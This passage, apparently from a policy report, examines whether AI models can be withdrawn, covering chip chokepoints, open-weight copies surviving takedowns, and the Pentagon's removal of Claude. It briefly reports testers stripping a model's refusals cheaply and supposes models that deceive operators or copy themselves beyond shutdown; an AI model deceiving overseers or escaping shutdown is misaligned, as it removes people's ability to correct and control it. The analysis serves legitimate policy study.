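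Barnett and colleagues describe two plans of their own. The simpler one, a moratorium on making advanced AI chips, would not withdraw models already in use. Chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, and rival countries could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that one had stopped. The authors believe that one country might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, and that it could delay dangerous AI by decades without controls on existing chips if it started soon enough. But when they wrote, in mid-2025, forecasters expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years, so each year of waiting leaves many more chips in place.

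Their other plan assumes that leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm. Governments would handle the emergency, then monitor existing data centres and either switch chips off or permit only approved work. They would also have to limit the publication of capable models and ban some research into more efficient methods, because otherwise a small, hidden stock of chips might eventually be enough. This plan comes closer to withdrawing AI as a class, but it is much more intrusive. The June letter worked because one company obeyed it, whereas this plan would need inspectors in many countries, including some that distrust each other.

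### How firmly the hardware chokepoint holds

In one respect, AI systems are becoming easier to cut off, because a few companies own a growing share of the computing power they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. According to Epoch AI, the five companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of their computing power from such companies.

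An order to the leading developers would not reach much of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they all stopped, the owners of the machines they had been using could rent them to someone else. A government that wanted to halt AI as a class would have to direct its orders to the owners of the chips.

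Most of those owners are within reach of US law, but Chinese companies are not. Epoch AI puts their share of computing power at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computers they rent abroad. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google's 5 million H100 equivalents are about a quarter of the world total, so adding the median estimate would raise the Chinese share to roughly 8%, and adding the top of the range would raise it to about 12%. A MUFG slide puts China's share at 15%, but it estimates computing power by country instead of by owner.

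Even 5% is plenty for this purpose. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training. A thousand of them would reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about a month, and Chinese companies own the equivalent of around a million H100s. A halt without China would therefore slow the largest projects but not end advanced AI.

US control over the supply of AI chips to China is also weakening at the design stage. During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after Nvidia paused its official exports. The US has responded by extending its controls. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the data centres are outside China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues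 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This rule has a firmer basis than the order against Anthropic because it covers a physical product that the government already regulated.

Using a chokepoint also gives other countries a reason to avoid depending on it. After the June order, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI, Sobhan reported. If the EU gets its own AI, a future US order will affect fewer people.

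Developers could also spread training over many sites. Companies usually keep training chips close together because the chips must constantly exchange updates, but newer methods need fewer exchanges. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers on three continents. That model was far smaller than the leading ones. A large run would still need many chips, so tracking chip sales could reveal it. Satellite images and inspections of big data centres would be less useful, because the developer might not be using one.

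The most serious gap in control is the hardware people own at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run open-weight models that matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier. If that interval still holds, a model with Fable 5's benchmark scores would run on such a card between December 2026 and June 2027. Matching Fable 5 in practice could take longer, since developers often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks. The gap is shorter on larger machines. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

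Improvements in software explain much of this. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compared the best open-weight models that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 gigabytes throughout. Between May 2024 and May 2026, their score on a widely used index of AI ability rose from 10 to 47, though scores on the index are not proportional to intelligence. Because the hardware had barely changed, limits on new laptops would not have prevented most of the gain.

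These computers can run capable models but cannot train the largest ones, so control over data centres would still slow the arrival of new abilities. That control could also become less useful for this purpose. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026), in *Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance*, reports a mathematical model in which extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains, until cheaply trained models perform nearly as well as expensive ones. This is a forecast, and the leading developers are still spending as if they expect the opposite.

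What governments could do in an emergency also depends on where a model runs. Barnett and colleagues think a dangerous AI confined to data centres would be fairly simple to shut down. If it has spread to personal computers, they are not sure that anyone could stop it. They suggest researching options such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

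## What happens to published model weights

Amazon and Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because no customer had a copy of its weights. When a model's weights are public, anyone may have a copy, so a recall depends on the fourth enabling condition, that someone can locate the units already in use.

### Why a downloaded model escapes recall

When a carmaker discovers a fault in its brakes, it lists the identification numbers of the affected cars, writes to their registered keepers and records each car as garages repair it. Medicines are harder to trace. A batch number on the pack shows when and where the manufacturer made it, and wholesalers know which pharmacies received the batch, but pharmacies often don't record which patient received which box. Pharmacists and patients can still check the batch number on the boxes they have.

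A site that hosts model weights, such as Hugging Face, may log the account or internet address that downloaded a file, but it cannot track the file after that. The person who downloaded it can copy it to one more machine or a thousand for little more than the cost of storage, and every copy works as well as the original.

The copies also have no serial numbers. Anyone can compute a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and identical files have identical hashes. A host can therefore search its own servers for exact copies of a withdrawn model, but the hash does not distinguish one copy from another or identify who holds copies elsewhere. A developer could try to keep a register by approving each person who downloads the weights. Meta did this with its first Llama model in February 2023, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum.

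Users often change the models they download, so exact copies are only part of the problem. Some users train a model further on their own data, which alters its weights, and others compress it. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, and rounding them to 4 bits shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5, usually with a modest loss of quality. Either change gives the file a new hash, and the user can publish the result under any name. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models built to depict identifiable people. An investigator who has two files can often tell from the weights that one model descends from the other, but if a company keeps its modified version on its own servers, outsiders can see only the answers the model gives.

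Most car recalls end in a repair, but this remedy also fails for open-weight models. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and users can reverse the repair. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a test on the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, and testers cut this to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

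### Three attempts at withdrawal

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, which they presented as one of the most powerful open language models, and deleted it a few hours later. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team said they had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, the sites from which Microsoft had removed it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

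The small cloud company OctoAI was already offering WizardLM-2 to its customers. It listed the model, a modified version of Mixtral 8x22B from the French developer Mistral, as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so someone looking for WizardLM by name would have missed it. After the withdrawal, OctoAI ran its own toxicity tests and published them as *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Another firm, Novita AI, still sold access in October 2025 on a page titled *microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b*, and in July 2026 anyone could still download a copy from Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page. Nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, so these companies had little reason to remove it.

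The second case involved a much more serious harm. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator the company Runway created with funding from Stability AI. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that it had been particularly implicated in producing child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 the model disappeared from Runway's page on Hugging Face, its main host. The headline does not establish whether the abuse was the reason.

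Users soon had a replacement. When a user of Hugging Face's forum asked why the original page returned an error, someone replied with a link to a repository "with the same content". Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page, which hosts that replacement, showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. Each figure covers roughly the previous month and includes automated downloads, so it is not a count of the people who used the model. Even so, the figures show that the model was still in heavy demand more than a year after its withdrawal. The fall may only mean that people had moved on to newer image generators.

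Microsoft tried again to withdraw a model in 2025, this time because of actual misuse. On 25 August it published VibeVoice, a set of models that turn text into long, natural-sounding speech and can imitate a voice from a recording. According to a page on PyPI (2025), a public software library, Microsoft deleted the largest version and the code on 4 September, but the page's author had already saved both. Microsoft said people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe what they had done, but impersonation is an obvious possibility.

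Microsoft first announced that it had disabled the code's page until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". It could not have met that condition, because other people had the weights. In a later notice on GitHub, Microsoft (2025) dropped the condition and stated only that it had removed the code. The withdrawal was also partial, since a smaller version stayed online in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection.

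Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the material. The maintainer of *vibevoice-models*, a mirror on Hugging Face, points out that this licence still applies to the weights already released. Microsoft therefore had no obvious way to use copyright to get the copies removed. In August 2026 Hugging Face still hosted a copy made from another person's copy, together with Microsoft's original documentation. In that documentation, Microsoft invites people to report undesired behaviour to it and promises that its team will update "this repository", but Microsoft does not control the repository that holds the copy.

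In each of these cases, the developer removed its own page, but Hugging Face kept hosting other people's copies. This is good evidence that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model on its own. It is much weaker evidence about what a government could do, because no law required Hugging Face to remove the copies.

### Chinese models in American companies

A government that wanted to go further would first have to find out who was using the model. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, published the results of an inquiry into this question that they had begun in April (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, press release, 2026). They are concerned more about dependence on China than about any particular fault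 in a model, and they advocate tougher policy. But most of what they report about American companies comes from the companies' own documents and briefings, which makes it more reliable than their conclusions about Beijing's intentions.

The chairmen studied three companies. The short-term rental platform Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, had built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese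 company Moonshot AI.

Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid or contracted with any Chinese developer, so a customs officer looking for imported machines or an auditor looking for licence fees would have found nothing. The companies did pay for computing, but a bill for rented chips need not show which model ran on them. DoorDash's count also leaves out uses that cost less than its $5,000 threshold, and some of those could still matter because a small model can handle sensitive data at very low cost.

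Composer 2 was harder to trace because Anysphere sold it under its own name. The public learned that it was built on a Chinese model only after an independent developer had identified the base. A customer trying to avoid Chinese models could have been using one without knowing. The chairmen describe this as a general problem in their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee. They write that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, which are much harder to find than a piece of equipment. They contrast this with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which was very expensive for Congress to remove but which engineers could at least see on a tower.

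Three companies are too few to show how common such use is, and the chairmen call them illustrative. As a wider measure, they cite Chinese models' 41% share of a year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. Downloads are a poor guide to use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while a hobbyist may try 50 models in a weekend. The figure probably does show that Chinese models are popular with American developers, but it covers downloads worldwide, so it doesn't measure their share of use in the United States.

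Several of the chairmen's 12 recommendations are meant to show who is running which models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which would work like the ingredients list on a food packet. A company selling software would name the models inside it, including any model its own was based on, and each business that built on that software would pass the list along. If a government later withdrew one of the models, a hospital or bank could search its lists instead of questioning every supplier.

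Software companies learned the value of such lists in December 2021, when researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component hidden inside a huge number of programs. Many organisations spent weeks finding out whether they had it. A bill of materials would probably have revealed the base of Composer 2 from the start. But it relies on suppliers to be honest and would not apply to someone running a model privately. It can therefore restore the fourth condition only among businesses that want to obey the law.

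The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, with a narrow procedure for exceptions. This would withdraw the models from certain uses only, similar to the rules that still allow DDT against mosquitoes that carry malaria. By July 2026, some government departments had already banned their staff from using Chinese models, according to a CNBC story quoted on Slashdot, while private companies could still use them.

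### What a ban could still achieve

A ban can still reduce the use of a model when copies survive, because most people get their models from a few sites and most businesses prefer to obey the law. A government could order hosting sites to delete the model and its known variants, forbid cloud companies to run it, and make businesses stop using it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

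Airbnb, one of the three companies in the House inquiry, runs its Qwen models on a service provider's computers in the United States, so a legal order could stop both companies from running them. DoorDash, another of the three, estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. If Congress banned these models, much of their use in American business would probably end within a year.

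Image models provide similar evidence. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing these models, announced a ban on those designed to depict real people, which users had often used to make pornography without those people's consent. Civitai acted partly because of new laws and partly under pressure from its payment processors. *Deepfakes on Demand* had found that Civitai hosted most of the variants it counted, so a ban there could affect much of the supply. The headline of 404 Media's article, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, described the effect on this kind of pornography as severe.

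Civitai gave the people who uploaded the models short notice before it removed them, and users resisted by organising an effort to archive them. They moved over 5,000 to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later reported. That is about one-seventh of the 35,000 variants counted in *Deepfakes on Demand*, but the comparison is rough because the two counts used different methods and dates, and other copies may be on sites that nobody has searched. The most popular models were also presumably among the first that people saved, so the share of use that survived could be larger than one-seventh. Even so, a model that people must look for in an archive will attract fewer casual users than one on a site they visit every day. Advance notice is sensible when a carmaker recalls cars, but here it gave users time to make copies.

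A ban would have less effect abroad. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Alibaba runs its own public repository, ModelScope, and would have no duty to obey an American order to delete a model. An American company that downloaded the model from ModelScope would be breaking the law, but a company in a third country might not be. Downloads also cross borders without the customs checks that a withdrawn medicine ordered from abroad usually has to pass.

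Car recalls are a fair standard for judging such a ban. In the United States, roughly a quarter of recalled cars are never repaired, but people still consider recalls useful. Regulators look at the share of recalled cars that have been repaired. The equivalent for an open-weight model is the share of its use that a ban ends. By this standard, a ban that ended 90% of a dangerous model's use would do better than most car recalls, even if thousands of copies survived on private computers.

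The comparison with car recalls becomes weaker over time. Unrepaired cars eventually go to the scrapyard, so a recall can finish. A file of model weights doesn't wear out and, unlike a car, can be copied, so one surviving copy is enough to supply everyone again if the ban lapses or people stop enforcing it. A government would therefore have to enforce the ban indefinitely.

### When removing most of the use is enough

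Whether 90% or 95% is enough depends on who causes the harm. Suppose an open-weight model has a million users, of whom 100 are determined attackers. A ban stops 95% of the ordinary users, because their employers obey it or the model becomes inconvenient to get. It stops only 10% of the attackers, who already have copies or know where to find one. In total, the ban removes about 95% of the use. Suppose also that the model causes $100 million of harm a year before the ban, and that each person who keeps using it causes as much harm as before.

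| Who causes the harm | Annual harm after the ban | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary users cause all of it | $5 million | 95% |
| Each group causes half | $47.5 million | 52.5% |
| Attackers cause all of it | $90 million | 10% |

The first row might describe a model that often writes insecure code or gives bad medical advice. Each use adds a little harm, so the harm falls in proportion to use, and the surviving copies matter about as much as the unrepaired cars. The third row might describe a model that does no harm in ordinary use but can help a criminal break into a bank. Here the ban removes as much use as in the first row but prevents very little harm.

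With these numbers, if attackers cause a share *h* of the harm, the ban removes 0.95 − 0.85*h* of it, which is less than half once attackers cause more than about 53%. A government deciding on a ban would therefore need to know how the harm is spread among users, and it can't work that out from the share of use removed.

In the third row the ban may do more harm than good, because it takes the model from 95% of the people who use it well. Security leaders made a similar complaint about the suspension of Fable 5, saying that policy restricts defenders but not attackers. The complaint is stronger here, because Anthropic's suspension cut off everyone, including attackers.

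For a catastrophe, whether anyone succeeds matters more than how many people do. Suppose each of the 100 attackers independently has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster with the model. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a ban stopped 10 of the attackers, the chance would still be about 60%. Stopping half of them would only lower it to about 39%.

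These results depend heavily on the assumption that a ban stops just 10% of attackers. That figure is plausible for a skilled criminal group, but many people who misuse AI are neither skilled nor persistent. The people who made fake pornography with models from Civitai wanted to do something harmful, but many of them presumably relied on a convenient site. A ban could stop a large share of such users. The third row describes people who are both dangerous and determined, a much smaller group than everyone with bad intentions.

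In late September and early October 2026, one such person broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports that the House chairmen cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The reports do not establish how much the model contributed, or whether the attacker could have managed with another model. Even if DeepSeek's model was essential, ending all lawful use of the company's models in American offices would not have protected the South Korean banks.

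### Published information or a persistent pollutant

A model that stays in circulation after its developer has withdrawn it resembles two older problems, persistent pollutants and published information. PCBs, for example, are oily liquids that manufacturers once used to insulate electrical equipment. The United States banned their production in 1979, but they break down so slowly that they are still in soil, fish and people. Published information also stays in circulation, because readers can keep and copy it whatever its author later decides.

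Models hidden inside other products resemble PCBs, which remain in old transformers and building sealants, often without the owner's knowledge. Under the Stockholm Convention, governments have had to identify that equipment before they could remove it, and an AI bill of materials would similarly help identify products that contain a model. But the total amount of PCBs can only fall once factories stop making them, whereas a single file of weights can be copied a million times. The weights also do nothing until someone runs them, while PCBs poison people regardless of anyone's intent.

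Published information is therefore a better comparison for open-weight models. The plans for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol, are an especially close example. An American group put them online in May 2013, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the group to take them down, relying on export controls, as the Commerce Department later did with Fable 5. The group obeyed, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites. The order probably stopped some curious people from getting the plans, but few who seriously wanted a gun.

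Weights differ from a book or a set of plans in two ways that partly offset each other. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, so governments can also intervene there, though their scope to do so is shrinking. But a capable model can do much of the work itself, whereas a reader has to understand a text and then do the work. A model that could also copy itself to new machines and keep running without anyone's help would be more like an infectious disease than a book or a set of plans.

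Published model weights do become somewhat less dangerous with age. Once software companies have fixed the flaws that a model can find, the model is less useful to an attacker, however many copies exist. Few people would now fear WizardLM-2, although anyone can still download it. But that is partly because far more capable open-weight models are now available, so the overall danger has not fallen.

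## How dependence raises the cost of removal

A government may be able to remove a model but unable to accept the disruption, because too much work depends on it. The fifth enabling condition is that a product has a bounded function, so people know what will stop when it is withdrawn. Airlines could list every flight that the grounded 737 MAX was due to make. A company that has given 20,000 employees a general-purpose model has no comparable list, because each of them can find a new use for it by typing a sentence.

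### Many uses, many replacements

A product with many uses needs many replacements, and any deadline has to allow for the slowest. Suppose a hospital uses a model for one task and has a 95% chance of having a substitute ready within six months. If it uses the model for 40 tasks, each with the same independent chance, the chance that all 40 substitutes are ready in time is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The hospital will probably have to keep the model beyond six months or leave some of the work undone.

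Asbestos was hard to withdraw because so many different products depended on it. It is strong, cheap and fireproof, and manufacturers put it into some 3,000 products, from roof sheets and floor tiles to brake linings. A substitute that worked in brakes did not solve the problem for roofs. By 2024, when the US Environmental Protection Agency banned chrysotile asbestos, only a few US uses remained, but the agency still had to set separate deadlines for them. Sellers of replacement car brakes had six months, and users of most sheet gaskets had two years. Chlorine plants, which used asbestos diaphragms, had at least five years to convert, and some had up to 12.

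PFAS are a family of thousands of extremely persistent chemicals used in waterproof jackets, firefighting foam, medical devices and the machinery that makes computer chips. *An overview of the uses of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* (Glüge et al., 2020) lists more than 200 categories and subcategories of use. When five European countries proposed an EU-wide restriction in 2023, companies and others submitted more than 5,600 comments. The countries' updated proposal of August 2025 covered eight sectors they had not assessed separately the first time, including printing, seals and military equipment. They had spent years preparing their original list of uses, and they learned of many of the missing ones only because users had reason to object.

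A list of AI uses would be harder to compile than a list of chemical uses, and it would go out of date sooner. A factory has to order a chemical and design a process around it, which leaves records. An office worker can start using a chatbot to check invoices without telling anyone, and the worker's manager may find out only when the chatbot is withdrawn and the invoices stop going out.

### The essential-use test

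Regulators can act without a complete set of substitutes if they sort the uses and let some continue. The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the best-known test for this in 1992. A use of an ozone-depleting substance counts as essential only if it meets both of these requirements:

- It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society.
- No alternative is technically and economically feasible and also acceptable for health and the environment.

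Hairspray failed the first requirement. Refrigeration met it but failed the second once other refrigerants were available. Asthma inhalers met both, so companies could keep making CFCs for them after ordinary production ended in developed countries at the end of 1995. The last CFC inhalers left the US market 18 years later.

Cousins and colleagues (2019) adapted the test to PFAS and divided their uses into three groups in *The concept of essential use for determining when uses of PFASs can be phased out*. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

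| Group | PFAS example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential | Ski wax | Writing advertising slogans |
| Substitutable | Most firefighting foam | Summarising customers' calls |
| Essential | Certain medical devices | Reading brain scans at night in a hospital with no specialist on duty |

The developer of a hosted model could apply such a test by cutting off some customers and keeping others. The US Commerce Department did something similar in June 2026, when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again before the public regained Fable 5. But the test is supposed to sort uses rather than customers, and a hospital that keeps its access can use the model to write slogans as well as read scans. Somebody would have to monitor the hospital's requests to prevent that.

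The test also assumes that an exempted use does little damage. This was true of inhalers, because damage to the ozone layer depended on the total amount of gas and inhalers used very little. A faulty AI model might do the most damage in uses that pass the test, such as running a power grid. Exemptions make sense for a model that is dangerous because the public can misuse it, but they are a poor response to one that deceives its operators, since the exempted operators would be those whose mistakes do the most harm.

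The alternatives to AI may also get worse over time. Drug companies used the years of exemption to develop inhalers with other propellants, so CFCs became less essential. For much of what AI does, the alternative is a person who knows how to do the work. If staff stop practising, a use that did not qualify as essential in 2026 because they could do it by hand might qualify in 2030. An essential-use exemption for AI would therefore need to include a duty to maintain the alternative, so that the organisations that prepared least for a withdrawal do not have the strongest claim to an exemption.

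### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense's removal of Anthropic's Claude models is the most instructive case so far of removing an AI model. It resulted from a contract dispute, not a fault in the models. Anthropic wanted safeguards against their use for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026 President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to a Reuters story in Air Force Times, this barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using the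 company's products after the six months.

The department had quickly come to depend on Claude. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract only in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Staff used it to search large datasets and write software. Palantir had built parts of Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. US forces were also using Claude in the conflict with Iran and, according to Reuters' sources, kept using it after the order. The department did not know everywhere Claude was in use, and had to tell contractors to assess and report how far they relied on Anthropic.

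The Pentagon found another supplier within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, when OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American. Software that uses a model usually sends its questions through a standard interface, so a programmer can often switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code. Yet in mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

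Replacing what people had built around the model was the slow part. Instructions that work well with one model can produce worse or less consistent answers from another, so developers have to retest them and rewrite some. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Developers elsewhere in the department could lose the agents they had made to sift through data. Military systems also need certification before they can run on classified networks, and they may need it again if their model is replaced. One contractor expected recertification to take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a new system in place of an existing one could take 12 to 18 months.

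People had to change their habits too. An IT contractor told Reuters that career technical staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some employees went back to searching data by hand in Excel.

A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to move fully to a competitor or keep the ability to return quickly to Claude.

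It was reasonable at the time to bet that the order would lapse. In June, agencies were eager to get Anthropic's Mythos model and had no clear guidance from the White House (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). Even in September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). If users expect an order to lapse, the easiest course for each of them is to wait, which leaves more of the product in place when the deadline arrives.

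Removal still went much faster than Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months, which, counted from March, would have ended between March and September 2027. On 10 September, a week after the six months had passed, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said Maven had moved months earlier and the department was on track to finish by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as calling the reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

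Saunders was talking about replacing an old system with a new one, and changing the model inside an existing system evidently took less time. Michael also had reason to describe the move as a success, since he had led the negotiations that broke down. His 90% figure measures how much work had moved, not how well the new arrangements perform. But he is unlikely to have invented a figure that thousands of users could contradict, so the removal was probably close to complete by autumn.

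Another official told Vincent that they pay for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The difference lies mainly in how the model connects to everyday work. GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. The official already had a choice of capable models, since OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the portal on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). An organisation loses the same connection to everyday work when it has to remove a model it has built into its systems.

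The case is limited evidence about safety recalls for two reasons. The department replaced one company's models with its competitors' models, so it never had to do without AI. Also, few of the people who resisted thought Claude was dangerous. They might have switched faster if they had, although many drivers left Takata's airbags unrepaired despite the danger.

### The court rulings and the off switch

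Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a risk, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and permanently blocked the measures before her. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), she found that the Pentagon may decide that Claude is unsuitable and stop buying it, but the government may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms by ordering other agencies to cut ties or telling contractors to stop unrelated business with the company.

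On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which blacklists Anthropic from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning in a legal brief that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

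Neither court required the Pentagon to keep Claude, but the litigation gave users a reason to think the order to remove it might not last.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A developer that can update, restrict or shut down a model can also recall it, but to a military customer, that ability means a private company might change or withdraw a system during a war.

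President Trump had already acted on this worry. In early June 2026, he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which, among other things, directs agencies to make sure that no vendor can disable AI that the military relies on. About a week later, his administration made Anthropic take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

The two actions are consistent if the government wants to decide for itself when to withdraw the model. An agency could, for example, keep a copy of the weights on its own computers and accept updates only after testing them. If the model then proved dangerous, the developer could warn the agency but could not shut off the agency's copy. The agency would make that decision, even though it would be the user with the most to lose from withdrawal. Officials who had spent months building a system around the model would have to weigh an immediate, visible loss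 against a warning they might not be able to verify.

A military has better grounds than most users for wanting this protection, since an enemy could exploit the sudden loss of a model. But hospitals, banks and electricity companies could make much the same argument. If each obtained a copy that no outsider could disable, a hosted model would become almost as hard to recall as an open-weight one, at least where a failure would be most serious. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their models down. Congress would have to decide how that duty applied to the military's copies.

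### Huawei and ZTE equipment

A slower American removal began in March 2020, when Congress passed a law to help telephone companies replace equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. As with Claude, officials worried about who controlled the supplier. The companies, many of them small and rural, identified about 24,000 pieces of equipment and services at some 8,400 locations.

Congress first provided $1.9 billion. The companies asked for $5.6 billion, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, approved claims of nearly $5 billion, so it could pay only about 40 cents for each approved dollar. By early 2024 only a handful of the 126 approved applicants had finished, and about 40% told the FCC they could not finish without more money. Congress covered the shortfall in December 2024, more than four and a half years after passing the law, and work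 continued after that.

The equipment in this removal had a far more bounded function than Claude did. It carried calls and data, its owners knew where it was, and other manufacturers sold replacements. The bounded function made it possible to estimate the cost, but the work still took time. Crews had to climb towers, and in remote areas a company that took down the old equipment before the new was ready would have left its customers without a signal.

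Replacing software does not involve rebuilding towers, which is the main reason the Pentagon could move most of its work in about six months. But money could again be a problem. The Pentagon could order and pay for a replacement, while a rural hospital or small town that had built its services around a withdrawn model would be in the same position as the rural telephone companies. If a government ordered a removal without paying for it, many such users would probably ask for extensions, and officials would find it hard to refuse.

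### What happens when access stops suddenly

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. Because the ban was unexpected and applied to one country, it gave economists an early chance to study the sudden loss of an AI tool. They could compare people in Italy with similar people elsewhere before and after the ban.

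In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT using the output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Relative to users in other European countries, Italian users' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Italians also searched online more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be abroad, and made more use of Tor, another tool for getting around blocks.

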